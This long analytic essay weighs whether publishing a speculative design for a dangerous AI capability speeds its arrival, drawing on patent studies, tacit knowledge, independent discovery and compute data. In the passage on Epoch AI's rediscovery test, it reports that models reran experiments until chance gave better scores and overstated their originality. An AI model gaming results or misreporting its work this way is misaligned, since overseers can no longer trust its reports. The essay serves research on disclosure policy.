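The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made secrecy orders permanent policy. Each order lasts a year, and the government can renew it. In *Do patents enable disclosure?* (2024), de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri studied orders on patents filed between 1982 and 2000. Nobody can cite an invention while it is secret, so they looked at the earlier patents it built on. For example, if patent B improves on an antenna described in patent A and the government makes B secret, other inventors can still build on A. The researchers can then see whether fewer of them do so than if B had been public.

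One study matched 505 patents whose follow-ups had been under secrecy orders for at least three years with 1,244 similar patents whose follow-ups had stayed public. The two groups had the same number of citations up to the date of the order. While the orders were in force, the patents with secret follow-ups received about 1.35 fewer citations each, a reduction equal to 41% of the sample average. The estimated reduction was 29% under a different statistical model.

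The loss continued after the orders ended. The reduction was 45% when counted up to five years after B came out. The averages that de Rassenfosse and colleagues report imply that in those five years alone, patents with a formerly secret follow-up received about 1.3 citations each, against 2.5 in the comparison group. If secrecy had only postponed the missing inventions, one would expect some catching up by then. The loss lasted longer than the one Gross found, perhaps because these orders were in force for longer.

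The two groups may also have differed from the start. The government hides inventions with military uses, and these may have fewer commercial successors even when published. To check this, de Rassenfosse and colleagues looked at secrecy orders that lasted less than a year. These orders did not delay publication, because examination took at least that long anyway, and they had no detectable effect on citations. This weakens the objection, but inventions that the government hides for many years may still differ from those it releases within months.

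The loss also varied with distance. It was small and statistically insignificant among inventors within 500 kilometres of the original patent's owner, and largest among those more than 1,000 kilometres away. Nearby inventors may have known enough from shared contacts and similar work to carry on. The orders banned all disclosure, including talks and scientific papers, so the researchers can't tell how much of the effect came from the missing patent document.

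### Would a speculative AI design have the same effect?

Together, these experiments strongly suggest that disclosure affects later invention. But for several reasons, the numbers may not apply to a design for an AI capability that nobody has built.

Most of the results measure changes in how many patents appear, while counterfactual acceleration is a change in when one particular thing appears. Converting one to the other requires an assumption, such as that follow-on inventions arrive at random but at a steady average rate, and that the capability is as likely as anything else to be among them. On that assumption, if the capability would have taken three years on average, the 14.7% increase in the study of the 1999 law would bring it forward by about five months, and the 41% reduction in the later secrecy study would delay it by about two years. These figures are probably too high. Hegde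 and colleagues found signs that inventors patented less original and less valuable ideas after the 1999 law, so many of the extra patents may have been minor variations rather than major new capabilities.

The experiments also concern inventions that somebody had already worked out. A patent must describe an invention in enough detail for a skilled reader to make and use it, and an inventor who pays to file one at least believes the invention is worth something. The reader of a speculative AI design has much less reason to think it will work. If builders were a third as likely to act on such a design as on a patented invention, each year of earlier disclosure would save about two months instead of five or six.

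However, the 1999 law could not have shown a very large acceleration, because it brought publication forward by two years or less. A researcher with a speculative design may be choosing between publishing now and never publishing. If nobody else would have had the idea for ten years, and the other inputs are ready, publication could matter far more than it did in any of these studies. The secrecy orders that lasted many years are the closest comparison, and they also show the largest effects.

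We can learn little from patents about people who misuse a technology, but the results give some indication of which readers gain most from disclosure. Distant inventors lost more from secrecy than those nearby, and small patent holders gained more from open access than large ones. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone". In AI, it would suggest that a published design helps competent outside groups more than the leading laboratories, whose staff often know what their rivals are working on.

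The secrecy results may also overstate what one researcher can achieve by keeping quiet. Wartime officials reviewed patent applications from every inventor, so a second person who filed on the same sensitive invention would probably have received a secrecy order too. An AI researcher who withholds a design can't stop others who think of it from publishing it.

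## Can a reader build the thing from its description?

Seeing a description earlier speeds up a technology only if the reader can use it. The patent studies provide little evidence on whether readers can, because anyone who takes out a patent has already invented something. The studies leave out readers who tried and failed or never tried.

### Papers, people and patents

Universities produce papers, trained people and inventions they patent themselves, all of which might help a company invent. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) estimated the effect of each on 3,372 publicly traded US firms, using data from 1986 to 2015.

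Firms with more university papers in their fields took out more patents. But a promising new technology attracts both academics and companies, so this doesn't show that the papers helped. Arora and colleagues therefore studied changes in university research that were caused by congressional politics rather than by how promising the technology was. Congressional subcommittees draft the budgets of the agencies that fund research. These budgets tend to be larger when a subcommittee has more Democrats, and smaller when one party dominates it.

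Suppose a drug company publishes mainly in biology, which depends on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a chip company publishes mainly in physics, which depends more on the Department of Energy. A change in a subcommittee's membership raises the NIH's predicted budget, and biologists publish more as a result. If papers help companies invent, the drug company's patents should rise relative to the chip company's.

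Arora and colleagues found no detectable effect of this kind when they estimated all three influences together. But they estimated that 10% more PhD graduates in relevant subjects raised a firm's patents by about 3%, while 10% more university patents lowered them by about 2.5%. University patents also reduced the firm's profits, perhaps because startups used the university inventions to compete with it.

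This need not conflict with the evidence that inventors cite papers more when the papers are free, because a company can cite more papers without inventing more, and the Energy Department's open-access rule had no detectable effect on large patent holders either. The study of listed firms could also miss slow effects. Patents typically cite papers that are eight to ten years old, but the study relates a firm's patents to the stock of papers a year earlier and discounts older papers by 15% a year, so a ten-year-old paper counts for about a fifth as much as a new one.

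The effect of papers is also hard to separate from the effect of people. A graduate student might read about a technique, spend two years getting it to work, and then take a job at a company that uses it. The study would count this as an effect of trained people, although it began with a paper. We therefore can't conclude from the study that companies could do without the papers.

Although the average response was weak, the published version of the study, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, reports that papers did more for life science companies and for firms near the technology frontier. A common explanation for differences between firms is that a company has to do its own research before it can use other people's.

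Leading AI laboratories look more like the frontier firms than like the average firm. Arora and colleagues name AI as a field where big companies kept doing basic research while companies in other fields gave it up. Companies' share of the papers at one leading machine learning conference rose from 10% in 2004 to 30% in 2016. So the average result probably understates how much these laboratories could gain from a published design. But they are also the readers most likely to have had the idea already, and they sometimes copy results that a rival has only announced.

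### What papers leave out

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. None got one working from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with people who had already built one. Advice from a go-between who hadn't built one was not enough.

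The laboratories kept some of the missing information secret because they were competing. An author who wanted to publish a complete design could include it. Tacit knowledge is harder to include, because the people who have it may not know that it matters. Collins later gave the example of the laser's electrical leads, which had to be short. Someone who copied a working laser would keep them short without knowing why, and so would have no reason to mention their length in a paper.

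Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi extended the argument to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed weapon designers, who said they relied on judgement that took years to learn from experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if every country stopped designing weapons and the last designers retired, much of this judgement would be lost, and anyone who wanted a bomb would have to partly reinvent it. They also point out that the countries that followed the United States didn't build a bomb any faster, although they knew it was possible. Soviet spies had obtained a detailed description of an American bomb by 1945, but the first Soviet test came in 1949.

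I don't

 think the Soviet delay is strong evidence for tacit knowledge, though, because much of those four years went into producing the plutonium. In the simple model of acceleration, that is a missing input, and it would have held up a team with perfect know-how too.

The best-known evidence on the other side is the Nth Country Experiment, which the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began in the spring of 1964. The laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that has published the declassified records, they produced a "credible" design in three years. The laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could do the same.

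Nobody built the weapon, so the experiment didn't test the step where Collins's laser builders got stuck. The physicists didn't have to obtain the material or manufacture any parts. When they needed a test result, they described the test on paper and laboratory staff supplied an answer. A real programme would have had to run the test.

The experiment tested whether people could work out a design for themselves once they knew that the thing was possible. They started at level two on the scale of concreteness, with a good deal of published physics, and reached level three. This result limits what an author can achieve by withholding a design. Publishing a similar design in 1964 would have saved a team like this one three years at most, and no time at all if the team had needed more than three years to get the material.

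### Rebuilding machine learning papers

Machine learning should depend less on tacit knowledge than building a physical device does, because the product is software, and a copy of a program behaves much like the original. Someone who builds from a paper can also test each attempt within hours or days and correct it. Still, papers often leave out how the researchers cleaned their data, which settings they tried first, or what they did when training became unstable.

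Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers without using their authors' code and succeeded with 162, or 64% (*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, 2019). For 50 of the papers, he wrote to the authors with questions. He reproduced about 85% of these when the authors replied, but only 4% when they didn't. The replies may have supplied details that the papers lacked, as visits did for the laser builders, but authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers.

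AI agents can now attempt the same work. In *PaperBench* (2025), OpenAI gave agents 20 papers from a leading conference and asked them to reproduce the results from scratch. The best agent earned 21% of the available marks. On a subset of three papers, people who had or were working towards machine learning PhDs reached 41% after 48 hours of work.

Those scores are well out of date. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that in 2024, models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes, succeeding about half the time. By early 2026, that task length had risen to about 12 hours. Agents have also become very good at the related but easier job of getting an author's released code to run and reproduce the published results. On *CORE-Bench*, a test of this skill from Princeton University, the best agent solved 21% of the hardest tasks in 2024, and Claude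 Opus 4.5 solved about 95% at the end of 2025. However, that job starts from level four, while a speculative design only reaches level three.

### Epoch AI's rediscovery test

A recent test by the research group Epoch AI bears on both having an idea and making it work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI then compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 had seen the paper that introduced this method.

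Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At equal training time, and excluding gains from lucky reruns, the figure was 15%. In the full report (Owen, 2026), Fable 5's method achieved 2%, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both overstated how original their methods were.

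The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included the paper. Astra got the highest score of the four by partly rebuilding the human method from memory. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but stopped after several experiments gave poor results. Neither matched the original, and Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, not just having them, is still a bottleneck.

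The newer models are more capable in general, so they might have outperformed the older ones on this task even if the description had not been in their training data. They could also have retained only part of the paper, or learned more than it contains if their training data included code or discussion of the method. And because the task required a novel technique, a model that recognised the published one had a reason to change or disguise it.

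A cleaner comparison would give the same model the same task with and without the paper. Epoch AI did give Fable 5 the full text, and it still fell short of the original result. So even a complete paper on a working method was not an enabling disclosure for Fable 5. The paper may still have helped. If it had raised Fable 5 from 2% of the gain to 60%, for example, that would have been a large benefit, even though the model still fell short.

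### Cheaper building and cheaper ideas

Agents that can turn a written idea into a working system let more readers use a published description. The time this work takes is falling quickly. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave people eight hours to speed up a model-training program with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. The task had a clear measure of success and people guided the work throughout, so the result is better evidence about engineering than about judging which ideas are worth pursuing.

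Easier engineering may matter most for speculative designs. A reader who would need a team and a year to find out whether a design works will usually do something else. If an agent can test it in a week, many more readers will try.

Agents that come up with ideas themselves reduce the speedup from publication, because they bring forward the date of independent discovery. Suppose an author publishes a design in 2027 that a small group could use. The group could hire the engineering skill it needs by 2031, or get it from agents by 2028. Without the publication, it would have the idea in 2032 on its own, or in 2029 with agents' help. Publication therefore speeds the group up by four years if agents supply only the engineering skill, but by one year if they also supply the idea.

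| What agents can do | Inputs ready | Built without publication | Built with publication | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2031 | 2032 | 2031 | 1 year |
| Build only | 2028 | 2032 | 2028 | 4 years |
| Build and find ideas | 2028 | 2029 | 2028 | 1 year |

Publication matters most in the middle row, where agents are good at building but poor at inventing. In the last row, publication matters no more than it did without agents, but the capability arrives three years sooner than in the first row even if the author doesn't publish.

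Current agents seem closest to the middle row for open-ended research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' own authors rejected both results.

AI agents do much better when they can score their own attempts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a model, such as deception. Public benchmarks measured each kind, and each training run took about half an hour on one chip, so an agent could try many methods. The best of these beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving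 the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point didn't improve the results.

That last finding suggests that a written idea can add nothing for an agent that can search on its own. But those ideas took a day's work at most. In Epoch AI's task, which also had a clear score, the agents came nowhere near a method that researchers had thought worth publishing. Chen and colleagues' agents also began by searching the literature, so they drew on many published descriptions, though not on those written by the 28 researchers.

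If someone could measure progress towards a dangerous capability automatically and with few resources, agents may therefore soon find a workable method without the author's design. Withholding the design would then delay the capability only slightly, and publishing the goal with a good way to measure progress might help a builder almost as much as publishing the design.

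## How soon would others have got there anyway?

Withholding a design delays a capability only until somebody else has the same idea, and causes no delay if the computing power and other inputs aren't ready by then. Sociologists and economists have studied how often people have the same idea independently. The best evidence on inputs is data on how much of AI models' performance comes from computing power and how much from methods that developers share.

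### How often two people have the same idea

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. One was the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), Robert Merton drew on 264 cases and argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. In his view, many discoveries look unique only because other researchers dropped their own work once they saw the discovery in print.

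The historian Derek de Solla Price suggested in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that chance could explain most of this. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people who each pick an apple at random from a tree with 1,000 apples. On average, 184 apples would have two pickers, 61 would have three and 15 would have four. The numbers in Merton's collection are very close, with 179 discoveries that had two independent discoverers, 51 that had three and 17 that had four. In this model, 368 people would pick an apple that nobody else picked, so somebody with a new idea would have about a 37% chance of being the only person of their generation to have it.

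That figure is only a starting point, because some ideas are much easier to find than others. Several people have probably already found a design that follows from last month's most-read paper, but one that depends on an unusual mix of fields may not have occurred to anyone.

Even when a second person makes the same discovery, it can be much later. According to the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, only about a fifth of the rival discoveries in Merton's collection were made within a year of each other, and about a third were ten years or more apart. Gregor Mendel published the laws of heredity in 1866, and Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns arrived at them independently around 1900. But Mendel's paper seems to have sped up genetics very little, since hardly anyone who could have used it noticed it before then.

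These gaps understate how long it would have taken someone else to have an idea, for two reasons. The lists include only ideas that at least two people found, so they omit any that a second person would not have found for a century. They also omit most of the long gaps, because other people usually stop looking for an idea once it is published. Suppose that for 100 ideas, the time until a second person would have had the idea is spread evenly between zero and ten years. Each discoverer publishes after one year, and everyone else then reads the paper and stops looking. Historians would find about ten cases of independent discovery, with an average gap of six months, although the true average is five years.

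The economist Jacob Schmookler objected that Ogburn and Thomas often counted two inventions as the same because they shared a name, when the devices were quite different. Some of the inventors credited with the same idea had therefore reached different ones.

When a discovery is kept secret, we can see how long others take to make it independently. In 1970 James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it in 1973. GCHQ published neither result until 1997. Outside the agency, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially Cocks's method in 1977. Secrecy therefore kept the working method from the public for four years. The delay was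 much longer for differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, which IBM researchers knew of in 1974 and Eli Biham and Shamir published in 1990. These are only two cases, though, and nobody can count the discoveries that are still secret.

Modern databases let researchers study close races more systematically. In *Scooped!* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied biologists who work out the shapes of proteins. These biologists deposit their results in a shared archive, which keeps the results hidden until publication. A second team that deposits a structure while a rival's is still hidden must have done nearly all of the work independently. Hill and Stein found that teams that lost such a race were only 2.5% less likely to publish, though their papers received about 20% fewer citations. Most losers of close races therefore leave a record, but a team that gives up before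 depositing anything doesn't appear in the data.

The origin of an idea gives its author some indication of how close rivals are to having it too. Before 2013, when two applicants claimed the same invention, the US patent office held a proceeding to decide who had invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020), in *The Paper Trail of Knowledge Spillovers*, found that the inventors in these disputes were 1.4 to 4 times as likely to live in the same area as comparable pairs of inventors. People who hear the same talks and share the same problems tend to have the same ideas. If a researcher's design grew out of conversations at a large laboratory, somebody else there will probably have it within months.

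### What rivals learn from somebody else's success

Proof that a capability is possible can speed up a rival's discovery even when it doesn't reveal the method. Suppose a laboratory has ten candidate methods, each of which takes a month to try, and believes there is a 50% chance that one of them works. Its chance of success in the first month is 5%. If five methods fail, the chance that one of the rest works falls to one in three, and the chance of success in the sixth month is under 7%. Many laboratories would give up at that point. If a rival then announces a success, and the laboratory is confident that the method is among its remaining five, its chance of success in the next month rises to 20%.

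Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls these "four minute mile" effects. Roger Bannister ran the first mile in under four minutes in May 1954, and John Landy became the second person to do it 46 days later. But Landy had been trying for years and might have done it that summer anyway, so the example also shows how hard the effect is to measure.

AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, is a better documented case. It won an international prediction contest by a wide margin in late 2020, but DeepMind didn't publish the full method until July 2021. According to Epoch AI, a small team of academics came close to reproducing the program within seven months, despite limited public information. The team knew more than the contest result, because DeepMind had outlined its approach at the contest's meeting, and they tried related ideas.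 This puts the disclosure between levels two and three on the scale of concreteness.

OpenAI disclosed less about o1, its first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. When OpenAI released a preview in September 2024, it said it had used reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, and showed that the model's scores rose with more training and more time to think. It did not publish the training method or the model's raw reasoning. Epoch AI notes that several laboratories still followed within months, sometimes using several times less computing power for training. DeepSeek released its R1 model, including the weights, in January 2025.

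DeepSeek was already working on related problems when o1 appeared, having published the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1 seven months earlier, in February 2024. The four months between o1 and R1 therefore don't measure how long it takes to go from an announcement to a working system. Without o1, DeepSeek might have produced R1 a year later or at nearly the same time. The case shows only that keeping a method unpublished gave OpenAI a short lead once others knew the method worked.

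A good argument for a speculative design might raise a laboratory's estimate of the chance that the approach works from 50% to 60%. After five failures, that is a much weaker reason to keep going than a rival's working system.

### Rumours and the Navier–Stokes problem

A rumour alone can start a search. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and there is a $1 million Millennium Prize for settling whether their solutions can break down. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that they can. Two researchers, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems but hadn't yet published.

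Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that, according to OpenAI, the effort began on 1 September, after its researchers heard that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They set their new model to work on the remaining ones, using roughly 10,000 agents at a cost of millions of dollars. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said they had heard rumours about Anthropic's models and were curious whether their own could do as well. He also said the two approaches looked different once OpenAI could see the other one.

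Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a research direction it learned about from his and Alpöge's work. He also raised the possibility that private material from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had played a part. OpenAI denied accessing either researcher's user data during the work. However, Mills reports that OpenAI thought it unlikely, but couldn't rule out, that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

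Even if OpenAI's account is entirely right, news of other people's success led it to spend millions of dollars on a problem it had not been working on the week before. On that account, OpenAI learned from the rumour roughly what current models could do, and its own model found the route to the proof. If Buckmaster's suspicion is right, OpenAI also learned which direction to search in, which would have saved it much more of the work. A difference between the finished proofs is some evidence for OpenAI's account, but a hint about where to look can lead to a different proof.

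Either way, the result probably came only a little sooner than it would have otherwise. OpenAI already had the model and the computing power, and it could have tried the problem on its own at any point that autumn. The other researchers were also close. Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof on 20 November, about ten weeks after OpenAI's (discussed in Terence Tao, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*, November 2026). Their proof shows that solutions can break down without an outside force on the fluid, which OpenAI's proof had used.

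### How much depends on computing power

Computing power, or compute, is the most expensive input to large language models besides ideas. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much compute and ideas each contributed to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

The paper uses a regression to predict each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from the amount of compute used to train it, its release date and its developer. The release date is a proxy for shared methods, since techniques that spread through the field should help everyone who trains a model later. The developer's identity is a proxy for its private methods, which the paper calls "secret sauce". The paper attributes whatever the regression can't explain to the particular model.

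The regression models the odds of a correct answer, corrected for guessing. Ten times as much compute multiplies the odds by about 2.2, which would take a model from 50% to 69%. For the same compute, a model from the last third of the period had about twice the odds of one from the first third. A developer in the first third would have needed 7.5 times the compute to match that improvement, so Mertens and colleagues describe shared methods as a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency.

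The table shows the change in log-odds that the regression attributes to each source. It compares the best models from the first and last periods, and also compares an early model that scored at least 15% with the smallest later model that could still do so.

| Source of the change | Best models: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest models scoring 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
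| Shared methods | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Particular model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded separately) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute alone accounts for more than the whole improvement at the frontier, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to it. Shared methods contributed 0.7 in both columns. That was only a quarter of what compute contributed at the frontier, but among small models it made up for half of a 50-fold cut in compute. A large developer can make most of its progress by buying compute, while a small one that can't afford more has to rely on better methods, and published methods are the ones it can get for free.

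The frontier result is less solid than it looks. The comparison starts from Meta's Llama 2, although OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 four months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, about 26 times as many as the paper gives for Llama 2. Starting from GPT-4 would reduce the growth in compute from 5,000-fold to about 190-fold, and compute's contribution from 2.9 to about 1.8. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is also an outside estimate, and it is eight times Epoch AI's rough estimate for xAI's Grok 4, which came out later. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, the contribution would fall further, to about 1.1. That is still more than shared methods contributed, but not by a large factor.

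The regression may also attribute some of the benefit of new ideas to compute. It assumes that a shared method helps large and small models by the same factor, but some methods help much more at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example. A design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. The regression would attribute much of the extra benefit to compute. The largest laboratories would gain the most from the publication of ideas like this.

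Small developers may have gained less from published methods than the table suggests, because another source of progress is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation is the main reason it has become so much cheaper to run a model of a given quality. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the small model in the table, by cutting down a larger model and distilling it. The compute figure for Minitron leaves out the compute Nvidia used for the larger model. A developer who had only read about the method, and had no large model to start from, could not have made Minitron with so little compute.

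Still, the 7.5-fold gain allows a rough estimate of how much time one shared idea saves a small developer. The first and last periods are about 20 months apart on average, so shared methods reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of about 3.4 a year. At that rate, a group with a tenth of the compute it needs would wait almost two years for better methods to make up the difference. An idea that halves the compute needed would shorten the wait by about seven months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits roughly that saving to the partial-network design in Davidson's example. The seven-month estimate assumes that nobody else would have supplied the idea in the meantime and that the group's budget stays fixed.

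Some ideas don't fit this arithmetic because they make a new kind of progress possible instead of reducing the compute needed for the old kind. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models and found that frontier progress looked less dependent on compute when they were included. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A speculative design for a dangerous capability may be closer to this kind of advance than to a halving of the compute needed.

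### Faster progress since early 2026

The data that Mertens and colleagues used end in March 2025, and the pace seems to have changed since then. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 of these models for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. By their measure, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A capability that needed the loss to fall by another 0.1 would have taken OpenAI about four and a half years at the old rate and about eight months at the new one.

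The cause of the change is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training. He also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, but doubts this. A more mundane explanation, from gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once.

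If that's right, OpenAI had compute that it couldn't use well until it found the missing ideas. A rival's published solution in 2024 could have saved OpenAI a year or more, even though compute explains most of the differences between models in the regression. The input that limits progress can change from year to year, and outsiders may not learn which one it was until much later.

The loss record discloses a result without the method behind it. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing it gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. A laboratory that had concluded pretraining was nearly exhausted now has evidence that it isn't. Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan also cautions that loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning stage.

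### How far open models are behind

The lag between closed models and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, shows roughly how long only the leading laboratories have a capability. Researchers usually measure it by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and comparing their release dates.

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that, on an index combining many tests, the best open-weight models had been four months behind since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. Some skills can take longer to spread. Open models were about seven months behind at reasoning about furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

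Cyberattack skills are more relevant to dangerous capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On the networks, it got about as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out, but significantly behind the strongest closed American models.

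| Capability | When measured | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | October 2025 | about 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Overall | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber | most of 2025 | 6–10 months | AISI |
| Cyber | mid-2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Cyber | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

AISI and Epoch AI used different tests and models, so the last two rows don't show that the cyber lag has grown. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made a large jump in cyber skills in April 2026, and AISI warned that its result didn't show whether open models would soon match that jump.

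Open-weight developers catch up in several ways at once, so these lags don't measure how long independent discovery takes. They read papers, hire people from other laboratories and work backwards from what a rival's product can do. They also make discoveries of their own, and DeepSeek's have been good enough for others to copy. And they train on the outputs of closed models, which can let them match a capability without learning how the rival achieved it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its model Claude. Epoch AI estimates that training on rivals' outputs might reduce the compute these developers need severalfold, and thinks it helps them keep up more than copying ideas does.

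Compute also affects the lag. Epoch AI compares laboratories whose compute differs about tenfold and doubts that copying ideas could make up for the difference, partly because the leaders can copy too. Even a laboratory that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. So if open-weight developers are four months behind on a capability that a closed laboratory has released, a full description on release day could save them perhaps a month.

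A leaked or published description could save others more time if it covers something the closed laboratory has built but not released. OpenAI said the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the company's best public model at the time. Nobody outside the company could train on that model's outputs or study what it did. Lags measured from public releases therefore understate how far others are behind the leading laboratories' private work, and how much time a description of it could save them.

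## What happened when other dangerous technologies were described in public?

For a few older technologies, letters, memos and records of attacks show who read a public description and what they did next. This evidence helps to show whether publication caused people to start work, redirected people who were already looking for something similar, or came before work that would have happened anyway.

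### Nuclear fission

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard began looking for a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that breaks up sets off others, and feared from the start that it could lead to a bomb. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. The historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that leading British physicists were unreceptive to Szilard's warnings. They thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

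Szilard was in New York in January 1939 when he heard that uranium atoms can split, a process called fission. If a splitting atom also released neutrons, those neutrons could split more atoms and sustain a chain reaction. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, warning him about bombs and saying he might later ask him to hold back results on whether fission releases neutrons. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot-Curie. Fermi said he thought every nuclear laboratory was studying fission, but he didn't mention secrecy.

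Joliot-Curie's team therefore believed they had many competitors, but only one other group, at Columbia, was doing a similar experiment. Both groups found the neutrons by mid-March. The French published straight away, while Szilard persuaded the Columbia group to ask their journal to delay publication.

Szilard and his friends then tried to persuade more physicists to keep their results secret. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who was first, but the journals wouldn't print them. Two prominent British physicists agreed to support the plan, and a rival laboratory in Washington promised to cooperate. On 6 April Joliot-Curie replied that he wanted to publish. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his team doubted that everyone would comply or that private copies could be kept from Germany. They had also heard of an American press report about the Washington laboratory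 and took it to mean that the secret was out, but the report concerned a different and harmless effect.

On 22 April 1939 the journal *Nature* published the French team's estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Several readers acted on it. George Thomson warned the British government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the French results set off official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

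This is good evidence that publication caused those programmes to start when they did, but it is less clear how much sooner they started as a result. The discovery of fission was already public, and newspapers had begun to discuss atomic weapons. The outbreak of war in September 1939 would have given governments a reason to ask physicists about uranium anyway, so the paper may have brought the programmes forward by only about five months.

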